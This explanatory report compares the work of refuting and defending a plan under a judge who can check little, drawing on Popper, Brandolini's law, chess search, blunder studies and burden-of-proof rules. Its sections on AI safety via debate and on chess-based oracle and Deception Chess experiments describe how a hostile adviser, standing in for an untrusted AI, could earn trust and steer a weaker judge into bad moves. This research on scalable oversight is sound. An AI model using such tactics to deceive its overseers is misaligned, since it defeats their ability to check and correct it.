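# Refuting versus defending a plan when the judge can check only a little

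## What refuting and defending a plan involve

In chess analysis, scientific publishing, computer security and AI safety research, one side often proposes a plan, another looks for flaws in it, and a third party with less time or skill than either has to decide between them. It matters which side has less work to do, because a procedure that relies on critics to catch bad plans fails if finding the flaws takes more work than the critics can do.

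*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue before a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though the paper adds that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. Brandolini's law, a popular internet adage, is the opposite claim that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it.

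Irving and colleagues' claim about lying and Brandolini's law can both be true, because the two compare different things. In the kind of debate Irving and colleagues have in mind, a debater loses if the opponent exposes a lie, so "to lie" means to get away with lying against an equally able opponent. In Brandolini's law, somebody only has to utter the nonsense. Refuting also differs, because a debater speaks to one judge, who has to listen, while someone correcting a rumour has to reach everybody who heard it, most of whom never asked for a correction.

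### Four costs

In this report, a *plan* is a proposed line of action or argument together with the claim that it works. The *claimant* proposes and defends the plan, the *refuter* tries to show that it fails, and the *judge* decides between them.

Refuting and defending a plan involve four kinds of work. *Making* is producing a plan that looks sound. The refuter does the *finding*, which is locating a flaw, and the *showing*, which is making that flaw visible to the judge. *Checking* is the attention the judge gives to confirming what the refuter has shown. People who call a plan "easy to refute" may mean that finding, showing or checking takes little effort, and the same plan can make one of these easy and another very hard.

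Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and fails if even one is false. Exactly one step is false, and a judge can check each step without looking at the others. If the judge has time for 20 checks and picks steps at random, the chance of finding the false one is 20/1,000, or 2%. For even odds, the judge would have to check 500 steps. But if a refuter identifies the false step as step 637, the judge can confirm that the plan fails by checking only that step.

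The judge doesn't have to search for step 637 because the refuter has already done so. A refuter with no better method than checking the steps in random order will check about 500 of the 1,000 on average, and all of them in the worst case. A refuter who knows the subject may go straight to the doubtful passage, but acquiring that knowledge also took work.

Random checks are much more likely to expose a plan with many flaws. If ten steps were false instead of one, the same 20 checks would find a false step about 18% of the time. Spot checks therefore protect decently against general carelessness but poorly against a claimant who has made or planted a single mistake.

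The claimant can't defend the plan by pointing to a single step, the way the refuter can attack it by pointing to step 637. A judge who wants to be certain that all 1,000 steps are true has to check every one. It takes less checking to ask the refuter to name a false step and to treat a failure to do so as evidence that the plan is sound. The strength of this evidence depends on how able the refuter was and how hard they looked. Irving and colleagues assume roughly matched debaters because a much stronger claimant might tell lies that the refuter cannot expose.

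In this example, showing the flaw takes almost no work because a number is enough, but often more is needed. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, and a refuter who says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The judge can't tell from the location alone whether the lemma is wrong. The two sides have to keep narrowing their disagreement until it comes down to a single inference that a person can follow without knowing the vocabulary. All of this work goes into showing a mistake the refuter has already found.

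### Witnesses

Computer scientists call evidence like "step 637" a *witness*. A witness is short and easy to check, though it may be very hard to find. A completed sudoku grid is one example, since it can take an evening to fill in but only a minute to check for repeated digits. The complexity class NP consists, roughly, of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

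The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, recently supplied a striking example. It concerns maps that take in several numbers and give out equally many, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. From the partial derivatives of such a map one can calculate its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some other polynomial map undoes the first one. As Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a map for which this fails. The mathematician John Baez (2026) gave it in full:

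$$F(x,y,z) = \big(y^2(3xy+4)(xy+1)+z(xy+1)^3,\;\; 3xy^2(3xy+4)+3xz(xy+1)^2+y,\;\; 2x-x^3z-3x^2y\big)$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because the output doesn't determine which of the three points it came from. A reader can confirm by hand that the outputs match. At the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the output is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. The determinant is more tedious to check by hand, but a computer algebra program can compute it immediately.

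The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture took far longer to find than to check. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*. The counterexample is 216 characters long, and within about a day of its announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had a version that a proof-checking program accepts (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

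A refuter can also know that a claim is false without having a witness that is easy to check. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that the number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. PrimePages' *193707721* records that Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not, but without finding its factors, so anyone who wanted to be convinced had to follow his argument. Frank Cole produced the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, 27 years later, in 1903, and from then on checking took only a long multiplication. The Mathematical Association of America repeats the story that Cole said the work took him "three years of Sundays", but the line comes from E. T. Bell, whose anecdotes historians tend to distrust, and *Hunting Prime Numbers* sees good reason to distrust this one too. A refuter facing an argument whose flaw nobody can locate may have only a suspicion, without even a proof like Lucas's.

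### Popper's asymmetry and Duhem's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the difference between confirming and refuting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no amount of experience can verify a universal statement, while one genuine counter-instance falsifies it. A single black swan disproves "all swans are white", however many white swans people have counted. Saying that a plan works is usually a universal claim too. It means that the plan works whatever the opponent replies, or whatever the weather does, within some understood range, so one reply that defeats the plan is enough to refute the claim.

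Which side has the advantage, however, depends on the form of the statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist". One unicorn would prove this claim, but no number of failed searches would disprove it. The claim that *some* workable plan exists combines the two forms. A refuter needs only one good reply to defeat a particular plan, but showing that no plan would work requires a good reply to every plan that anyone might propose. A critic who refutes one design for a bridge has not shown that the river is impossible to cross, though the criticism can easily give that impression.

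Popper did not think the logic of refutation carried over neatly into practice. A measurement may be mistaken or an observer biased, so in practice a single conflicting result is never enough to overthrow a theory. Every test, even one that turns up a counterexample, has to stop at some plain statement of fact that the researchers agree to accept for the time being. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which settles what happened for the purposes of the case but which a later court may overturn.

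The French physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a deeper difficulty some decades earlier. A hypothesis in physics yields no prediction by itself. The physicist has to combine it with other assumptions, including some about the instruments. If hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply a prediction P, and P turns out false, then H, A₁, …, Aₙ are not all true. As Duhem put it in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist learns that there is "at least one error", but does not learn where it is.

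Duhem's own example concerns polarised light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarised ray runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He set up the experiment and no bands appeared, which seemed to refute Neumann's assumption. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep Neumann's assumption by giving up this second one and measuring brightness by potential energy instead.

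Some such manoeuvres are excuses, but beforehand they look the same as the legitimate ones. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, looked for an eighth, and found Neptune in 1846. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares this with the case of Mercury, whose orbit also differed from the prediction. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist. Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity. Popper eventually accepted that adjusting auxiliary assumptions is a normal part of science and objected only to adjustments made solely to avoid a refutation.

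Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, and contrasted this with a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine them one by one. The 1,000-step plan above can be examined like a watch, and so can the Jacobian conjecture, where the claimant can answer a refutation only by disputing the arithmetic. A scientific theory or a business strategy is more like the patient. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but the claimant can still say that the fault lies elsewhere.

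How much Duhem's argument helps the claimant depends on what the claimant set out to defend, because it protects only a single hypothesis inside a package. If the plan was to build this bridge from this steel on these foundations, and the bridge falls down, the plan has failed whichever assumption was at fault. The claimant can come back with a repaired plan, but then the refuter has to search for flaws again.

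### Where Brandolini's law comes from

Brandolini's law began as a tweet by the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini in January 2013. According to an account reproduced in the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched a television talk show in which the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attacked each other. The saying spread after someone photographed a slide of it at the XP2014 software conference on 30 May 2014. The economist Frédéric Bastiat had made the same complaint in 1845, writing that opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while answering it took long and dry dissertations.

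Brandolini's law began as a remark on Twitter, and Brandolini did not measure anything. Bon Pote, a French site that has written about the law, says the literature on it is thin because of that origin. Some anecdotes do fit the law. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, said he spent three days checking a COVID-19 video that took 15 minutes to make. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a ratio of nearly a hundred to one, well above Brandolini's ten to one, but it is only one video and presumably a memorable one.

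The closest thing to a measurement of effort is data on delay. First Draft's *Recent research reveals false rumours really do travel faster and further* summarises a study of Twitter in which true rumours were often resolved within two hours, while false ones took about 14. Another project found a lag of roughly 13 hours between misinformation and the fact-check that answered it. These figures are weak evidence about effort, because a fact-checker who hears of a rumour twelve hours late and refutes it in one hour produces the same lag as one who hears of it immediately and works on it for thirteen hours.

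Counts of messages are, if anything, evidence against Brandolini's law. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) looked at tweets about fake COVID-19 cures and about the supposed link between the disease and 5G phone networks, and concluded that people were countering the misinformation at the same rate as others were spreading it. The volumes of the two kinds of tweet had rank correlations of 0.88 for fake cures and 0.85 for 5G. On a strong reading of the law, the refuters should have been heavily outnumbered. But among ordinary users, countering tweets without a link to a professional fact-check were several times as common as those with one. Typing "this is false" takes no more effort than typing the falsehood, and it gives a judge little to check. What Yates did takes far more work, and the study doesn't measure that work.

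So no measurement supports the factor of ten. Refuting does seem to take more work than claiming in one common situation, where the claimant needs no evidence and the refuter does. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that fake news is cheap because its makers skip the reporting that good journalism pays for, and adds that a correction does nothing for a person who believed the story and never sees the reply. The work of showing the refutation, which in a debate means showing it to one judge, grows here with the size of the audience. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, cites Brandolini for a similar class of tasks, such as fact-checking every statement in an essay, where checking can take longer than writing did. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. For example, once someone has written an answer key, a competition problem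 is trivial to mark.

According to the undated entry *Brandolini's Law*, Elliot Temple rejects the law altogether because he holds that one decisive error refutes an idea, however much or little work the idea took to produce. This is right about a chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the ones before it, but it helps much less with a list. If a video makes twenty separate claims and a critic disproves one, a viewer can go on believing the other nineteen. Yates had to check every claim in the pineapple importer's video because the importer had never joined them into an argument that one error could refute.

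## Chess: one reply is enough, but someone has to find it

In chess, unlike in a video that makes twenty separate claims, one decisive error defeats the whole plan. Chess also has exact rules and programs that play far better than any person, so researchers can count the work each side has to do and can usually find out afterwards who was right.

### The game tree

The possible continuations from a chess position form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move leads to a new position with legal moves of its own. A move by one player is a *half-move*. Unless very few pieces remain, there are too many branches to follow to the end of the game, so an analyst usually stops after some number of half-moves and judges the positions reached, the *end positions*, by material and factors such as king safety.

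To defend a proposed move, the claimant needs a good answer to every reply the refuter could make, and to every reply after that. The refuter needs only one good reply, but then takes on the same burden and must have an answer to everything the claimant can try next. A reply that wins a bishop against one defence but loses the queen against another does not refute the move.

Let each side have *b* legal moves at every turn, and let the analysis run for *n* half-moves, starting with the refuter's. The refuter's case contains one move at each of the refuter's own turns and all *b* moves at each of the claimant's. The claimant's case is the reverse. Since the refuter moves first, the refuter has the extra turn whenever *n* is odd. The numbers of end positions that the two cases have to cover are

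$$\text{refuter: } b^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} \qquad\qquad \text{claimant: } b^{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$$

where the brackets round *n*/2 down and up to a whole number. Aske Plaat's 1996 thesis, *Research Re: search & Re-search*, derives these counts for games in general and gives about 35 as the number of legal moves in a chess position. With a rounder *b* = 30 they come out like this:

| Half-moves *n* | Refuter's case | Claimant's case | Both cases together | Whole tree |
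|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 59 | 900 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 929 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 900 | 1,799 | 810,000 |

At three half-moves, the refuter has to cover 30 end positions and the claimant 900. The refuter's advantage is never more than one factor of *b*, however deep the analysis goes, and it disappears when *n* is even. Adding a fourth half-move removes this advantage because the refuter must now cover 30 further tries by the claimant at the end of each line.

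The gap between the refuter's case and the whole tree is much bigger, so most of the refuter's work is in the search. A refuter with no idea where to look may visit 27,000 end positions to build a case that needs only 30. If somebody names the right first reply, at most 30 × 30 = 900 are left to search. The logic of refutation saves a factor of 30 at best, while knowing which moves to look at saves a factor of 900 after only three half-moves, and more with each further half-move.

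A refutation in chess is not always a short witness like "step 637". At eleven half-moves, the refuter's case covers 30⁵ end positions, or 24.3 million. Chess players can manage this many because most defences obviously lose, and an experienced reader can dismiss them without seeing each one played out.

### Alpha-beta search

Chess programs have used the principle that one reply is enough since the late 1950s, in a method called *alpha-beta search*. Suppose a program is choosing a move for White and has found that move A leaves White a pawn ahead even against the best replies. The first reply it tries against move B leaves White a knight behind. The program can drop B without checking Black's other 29 replies. Some of them might be even worse for White, but none can make B better than A, because Black can choose the reply that wins the knight.

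Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, worked out how much this can save. Their theorem, which *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) restates, has a demanding condition: in every position, the first move the program tries must be the best one. If so, the program examines exactly

$$b^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} + b^{\lceil n/2 \rceil} - 1$$

end positions, which is the column for both cases together in the table above. The program needs both cases because it is after a number, such as "White is a pawn ahead". One case shows that White can get at least that much, and the other shows that White can't get more. They have one line in common, the one in which both sides play their best moves, and so the formula subtracts one. When the only question is whether a plan fails, the side that is right can manage with its own case alone.

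A program that always tried the best move first would have to identify that move before searching, so the condition leaves out the work of finding it. With the worst possible move ordering, alpha-beta search visits the whole tree.

Plaat calculates that a 1990s program that evaluated a million positions a second and had two hours for 40 moves could look at about 180 million positions per move. Without pruning, that is enough to search five half-moves ahead (35⁵ is about 53 million) but not six (about 1.8 billion). Pruning with perfect ordering would let it search up to twice as deep. Programmers have reported search trees within 50% of the minimum size, partly by ordering the moves so that likely refutations come first. They could do this because they already knew a good deal about what refutations in chess tend to look like.

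### An overlooked reply in print

A famous example is a four-piece ending that G. E. Barbier, the chess columnist for the *Glasgow Weekly Citizen*, published in 1895. He said Black could draw. White has a king on b6 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d5. (Letters name the files from left to right as White sees them, and numbers count the ranks from White's side.) White pushes the pawn to c7, one step from promotion.

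Black's rook can't stop the pawn directly, so it checks White's king from d6, d5, d4 and d3 in turn. The king walks down the b-file from b5 to b3. Stepping to c5 after the first check would be a mistake, because the rook could drop back to d1. If the pawn then became a queen on c8, the rook would check from c1 and win the queen behind the king. After the check from d3, the king goes to c2, and the rook has no safe checks left.

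Barbier's drawing idea is for Black to play the rook to d4 at this point. If White then promotes to a queen, the rook goes to c4 with check, and White has to capture it with the queen or lose the queen. After the capture, Black's king has no legal move and Black has no other piece to move, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

Fernando Saavedra, a Spanish priest living in Glasgow and not a strong player, saw that White can promote to a *rook*. The check on c4 now fails because, if the new rook captures there, Black's king can still move to a2, so it isn't stalemate, and White mates on the next move. White also threatens mate by moving the new rook to the a-file. Black has 15 legal moves. Fourteen lose Black's rook or allow mate immediately, and the other puts it on a4 to block the file. White's king then moves to b3, attacking that rook and threatening mate with White's own rook on c1, and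 Black can't stop both threats.

Like the refuter's case in the game tree, Saavedra's refutation consists of one surprising reply and then an answer to each of 15 defences, though a reader who knows the rules can quickly dismiss most of them. Checking the refutation takes a few minutes with a board. It was hard to find because a habit that normally saves work hid the answer, and the size of the tree had little to do with the difficulty. When a pawn promotes, players try a queen first and rarely try anything else, because a queen can do everything a rook can and more.

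With more pieces on the board, published analysis can stay in doubt for much longer. At the 1962 Olympiad in Varna, the 19-year-old Bobby Fischer reached a clearly better position against the world champion, Mikhail Botvinnik, but the game ended in a draw. Fischer gave it 14 pages of notes in *My 60 Memorable Games*, according to ChessBase's *The old riddle of Botvinnik vs Fischer*. Experts went on asking whether Fischer, who played Black, could have won. In *Riddle solved*, Müller (2020) announced that ChessBase readers had shown that he could have. This was 58 years after the game and more than two decades after a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match.

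### How well players find refutations

Psychologists have long doubted that people are good at looking for reasons they might be wrong. In an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960, participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 by proposing other triples. The rule was any three ascending numbers, so trying 3-5-7 would have exposed the mistake of those who suspected "even numbers going up". But they mostly proposed triples that fit their guess, such as 10-12-14. Some researchers concluded that people can't really set out to falsify their own best guess.

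Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, looked at whether expertise changes this. They recruited ten experts (mean rating 2,240) and ten "experienced novices" (mean rating 1,509) from the Irish Chess Union. (Ratings run from about 1,000 for a beginner to a little over 2,800 for a world champion, and a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% of the available points.) Each player had three minutes to choose a move in a position while thinking aloud, and afterwards said whether each line they had considered was good, bad or neutral for them. The chess program Fritz 8 then evaluated the positions those lines led to. A line counted as a falsification if the player's judgement and the program's evaluation were both bad for the player, and as confirmation bias if the player judged it good but the program's evaluation was bad.

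The published comparison covers five masters and five novices on three ordinary middlegame positions. The masters averaged 3.2 falsifications each and the novices 1.2. The masters also considered more lines, but that doesn't explain the difference, because falsifications made up about 27% of the masters' scored lines and 14% of the novices', based on the study's averages. The novices showed somewhat more confirmation bias, with 2.6 instances against 1.6, though that difference could easily be chance.

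Ten people is a very small sample. The reported p-value for falsification, .039, also comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures gives about .08, above the usual threshold of .05. Fritz could evaluate only half of the lines. In another quarter the player had skipped an essential move, and one master listed two pawn moves in a row without mentioning the opponent's move in between. The masters also judged lines of every kind more accurately, including the good ones, so the result may reflect an ability to recognise trouble more than a habit of looking for it. It is still reasonable evidence against the strong view that people can't refute their own plans.

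A much larger body of evidence comes from endgames. Computers have solved every position with up to six pieces, kings included, by working backwards from finished games. The resulting *tablebases* list the outcome of each position with perfect play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used them to identify every blunder in 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server, mostly in very fast games, and 880,000 by the world's strongest players in tournaments. A blunder is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

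The proportion of legal moves that were blunders was the best predictor of whether a player would blunder. Raising that proportion by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points did. Players rated 2,700 blundered more often in positions where nine moves in ten were blunders than players rated 1,200 did where three in ten were. Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders in a sample where guessing would be right half the time. They were 75% accurate using features of the position, 55% using the players' ratings, and 53% using the time left on the clock. Accuracy using ratings rose to 62% when the comparison was between different players in the same position.

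The blunder rate rose steeply in the last few seconds on the clock but was nearly flat when players had more than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, presumably because people think longest when they don't know what to do. These were mostly three-minute games, so we can't infer much from them about what an analyst could find in a week.

Anderson and colleagues also considered what happens after a blunder. If most of the opponent's replies are mistakes, the opponent may fail to punish the blunder, and the player choosing the move may likewise fail to see that it is bad. Consistent with this reasoning, blunders in positions with only one correct move were more common when they were hard to punish. In positions with only one wrong move, blunders were less common when they were hard to punish, and the researchers leave the reason open. Where the first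 pattern holds, the bad plans a refuter faces will tend to be harder to refute than bad plans in general.

Oddly, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in a few common endgames, even though they had a forced win. A later section covers the broader question of how rising skill affects the balance between the two sides.

### Stopping too early

Programs also miss refutations when they stop too early. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, Barthelemy (2025) used the program Stockfish to evaluate the 960 starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces. At a search depth of 10 half-moves, the position that looked best for White scored +5.89, equivalent to being more than a rook ahead. The next two scored +3.41 and +2.19. At depth 15 the highest score for any position was about +1.16, and at depth 30 it was +0.81. None of the top three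 positions at depth 10 was in the top three at depth 20 or beyond.

The averages over all 960 positions hardly changed with depth, so the shallow evaluations were not useless, but the extreme ones failed. Part of the reason must be selection. The highest of 960 rough estimates will tend to be those with the largest errors in White's favour, so they were likely to come down with deeper search. The same thing happens when someone compares many plans quickly and picks the one that looks best. That plan is more likely than the others to have a refutation just beyond where the search stopped, so a very confident evaluation after a short search is a reason to search further.

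Deeper search does not make the two sides' work equal, either. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that people often reach on the website Lichess and that Stockfish scored within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Park compared White's results in each position with what the players' ratings predicted. The typical position favoured one side, sometimes White and sometimes Black, by about two percentage points.

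Two points is a small effect, but it was consistent. Park measured each position in two separate groups of accounts, and positions with a tilt of ten points in one group had a tilt of about seven in the other, after allowing for the general character of the opening. The pattern appeared again in games from eight months later. In the 71 positions where the tilt was at least five points in the same direction in both groups, the disadvantaged side spent about 67% longer on its move than the favoured side, after Park adjusted for the type of game and the move number.

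Players choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may know it better than their ratings suggest. Park therefore doesn't claim that the positions themselves cause the difference. If they do, then both sides can have an adequate answer to everything while one has to work harder to find its answers. A claimant who calls a plan sound because the computer rates it equal may be right and still lose with it.

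### When the judge is the weakest player

In all of these studies, whoever searched for the refutation also acted on it. A weak player who takes advice from stronger ones is in the position of the judge. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) suggests training chess programs to study this situation, as practice for dealing with an "oracle", a powerful AI system that can only send and receive messages and whose aims its users don't know.

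In their proposal, a player faces an opponent of about equal strength with help from one adviser much stronger than both. Chance decides whether the adviser wants the player to win or to lose. The player knows the odds but not which goal the adviser has, and a hostile adviser is likely enough that ignoring all its advice would be better than following all of it.

A hostile adviser has to recommend moves that look good and turn out to be bad only a few moves later, because the player would stop listening if the moves were obviously terrible. It has to pick plans whose refutation the opponent can find but the player can't, which takes some knowledge of how people see a chessboard. The adviser gives itself away if the player spots the refutation in time, or if the opponent misses it and the player sees it afterwards. And if the adviser builds trust by giving good advice first, the player may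 end up with a position too strong to lose.

The best move sometimes looks very strange to a person, and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. A friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend a good move that also looks good instead of the best one.

Miller and colleagues suggested a simple way to measure whether advice has any effect. The player picks a move before hearing from the adviser, and may then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposes. Miller and colleagues also suggested letting friendly and hostile advisers argue in front of the player, much as in the debates Irving and colleagues had proposed. The paper contains no results, and such evidence is scarce in general. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that psychologists have studied confidence and reliance on advice in human players, but that these questions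 are less developed for artificial players.

#### Deception Chess

Members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version in which all the advisers were people, following an idea from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was one of the advisers. Alex, a weak player, played White against a computer with three stronger advisers, one honest and two secretly trying to make Alex lose. Alex and the advisers discussed the moves in a chat for about two and a half hours. Zane roughly estimated the ratings at 800 to 900 for Alex, 1,200 to 1,300 for the computer and 1,500 to 1,600 for the best adviser.

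Alex won without working out which adviser was honest. Zane, the honest adviser, recommended moving the queen to d5. One of the deceivers called this a plot to get the queen trapped and suggested d3 instead. Alex followed the deceiver, and computer analysis later showed that d3 was the best move. Afterwards Alex thought it 70% likely that this deceiver was the honest adviser. Near the end, Zane proposed a sacrifice leading to a simple winning endgame, but nobody trusted it. The deceivers had given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to earn trust, and the computer opponent made several elementary mistakes, including giving away a pawn for nothing.

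The skill gap between player and advisers was wider in the second game. The player, Max, was new to chess, while the advisers were rated around 1,900 on Chess.com. Again, one adviser was honest and two were deceptive. Max lost. The advisers found they could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead, so they had to argue from general principles, which the deceivers could do as convincingly as the honest adviser.

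The losing mistake could be refuted in one half-move. The two queens stood next to each other, each able to capture the other, and a deceiver suggested using a knight to take a rook in the corner. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook, and White captured Black's queen on the next move. Even a beginner could have checked the refutation given a minute to look. Max had also misunderstood the notation more than once and had thought that only one of the advisers was lying.

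The two games had different players, different opponents and a lot of confusion, so they can't show whether honest advice prevails, or even that a wider gap in skill helps the deceivers, although the organiser worried that it does. Readers pointed out that the advisers could have settled many disputes by playing the position out against each other while the player watched. Zane ruled this out because nobody gets a trial run of the real-world decisions that the game was meant to imitate.

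#### Two written debates

In *AI debate*, Richard Willis gave readers of the same forum a written exercise. Willis wrote the parts of two pairs of imaginary AI advisers, with one honest adviser in each pair, and asked readers to choose between the moves they recommended. The text was fixed in one debate, while readers could ask questions in the other.

The fixed debate went badly because the lines were too long. A reader rated about 1,450 on Chess.com wrote that after about three moves they couldn't rule out hidden traps, so they could only go with whichever adviser was more persuasive. Another, rated 1,900, couldn't follow the disputed line either. A much stronger player, rated 2,100 on the American scale, called one of the honest adviser's arguments total nonsense and chose the other move. Willis replied that the argument was a genuine opinion, but conceded that the puzzle was poor because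 both moves were playable and the difference between them was small.

The debate with questions had a much clearer right answer. Adviser C recommended the quiet pawn move h3 for White, which a computer scored at +2 for White. Adviser D recommended the more aggressive h4, which the computer scored at −2. The reader with the 1,450 rating questioned both at length, chose h4, and was about 75% confident that D was the honest adviser.

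D's opening statement had already mentioned the refutation, in which Black answers h4 by capturing a pawn on g4. D dismissed it with a series of checks and captures that left White ahead in material. The line stopped there, but Black is winning despite having less material. So the reader knew the refuter's one reply but not the follow-up. All the reader's trick questions were about a different reply, a knight move to e4. Even after seeing the computer's verdict and looking six moves ahead, the reader still couldn't see why Black was winning, and concluded that 75% had been far too confident.

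Adviser C could have challenged D's line, and Willis thought asking C about it would have revealed the disagreement. But the advisers answered only readers' questions and did not respond to each other, so the reader had to work out which part of D's argument to doubt before anyone could help.

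## What a judge with little time can decide

A rule that made adviser C name the weak point in D's argument would have helped the reader in Willis's second debate. Courts and debating competitions have long used such rules, including rules for when the judge still can't tell who is right. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much a judge can decide under some of these rules.

### Who loses when the judge can't tell

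A court has to decide a case even when the evidence is unclear, and the burden of proof determines which side then loses. American lawyers split this burden into two parts. A party must first meet the burden of production by presenting enough evidence for the jury to consider a question at all. The party with the burden of persuasion then "bears the risk of failing to convince the jury", as the textbook section *§ 7.03 Burden of Persuasion* puts it.

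The burden of proof can be light or heavy. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh gives preponderance of the evidence as the usual standard in civil cases and treats anything stricter as an exception. Preponderance means that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. So a judge who is 70% sure of a claim should find for the claimant in an ordinary civil case and acquit in a criminal one. Who has the burden hardly matters under the civil standard unless the evidence is almost evenly balanced, but it matters a great deal under the criminal standard, because the refuter can win without showing that the accusation is false.

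By default, the burden of proof falls on the side that asks the court for something, which isn't always the side with the plan. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents objected to the education programme that a school district had drawn up for their disabled child. The statute didn't assign the burden to either side, so the Court put it on the parents because they were seeking relief. The parents, who were refuting the plan, therefore had to prove that it was inadequate.

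A tie can also go to the person making the claim. The U.S. Department of Labor used to apply this "true doubt" rule to some claims for injury and illness benefits, including those of coal miners, when the evidence was evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in 1994, in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, because a federal statute puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order. Compared with the current rule, the true doubt rule leads to more undeserved payments and fewer undeserved refusals, without making the evidence any clearer.

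In competitive policy debate, which American schools and universities hold between teams of two, the affirmative team proposes a plan and the negative team attacks it. By a further convention, the judge treats any argument a team never answers as conceded, even if it was weak. This saves a lot of work for the judge, who only has to weigh the points both teams have addressed. But it rewards a team for making more arguments than the other can answer, and debaters cope partly by talking extremely fast. If an objection takes 15 seconds to state and 45 to answer, the negative team can state 32 objections in an eight-minute speech, and the affirmative team would need 24 minutes to answer them all.

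### A listener who can check one fact

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, looked for the rules that lead a hurried listener to the fewest mistakes. In their model there are five facts, each favouring one of two debaters, and the debater favoured by at least three should win. The debaters know all five facts, but the listener knows none and has time to hear only two. Debaters can't lie, but they reveal only the facts that help them.

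Five facts, each either favourable to the speaker or not, can combine in 32 ways. Suppose that only one debater speaks, and wins by showing any two favourable facts. The listener then makes a mistake whenever the speaker has exactly two, which happens in 10 of the 32 combinations. The listener can reduce the mistakes to four by putting facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and demanding two favourable facts from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has two in the same group, while a speaker with only two can meet the demand only if they are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

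Hearing one fact from each debater at the same time is slightly worse, with at least five mistakes. Letting one debater speak and the other reply reduces the number to three, provided the listener accepts only certain replies. In Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, only fact 2 answers fact 1, and only fact 4 answers fact 3. A refuter who answers 1 with 3, or 3 with 1, loses even though all five facts carry the same weight, because giving a different reply in effect admits to not having the expected one.

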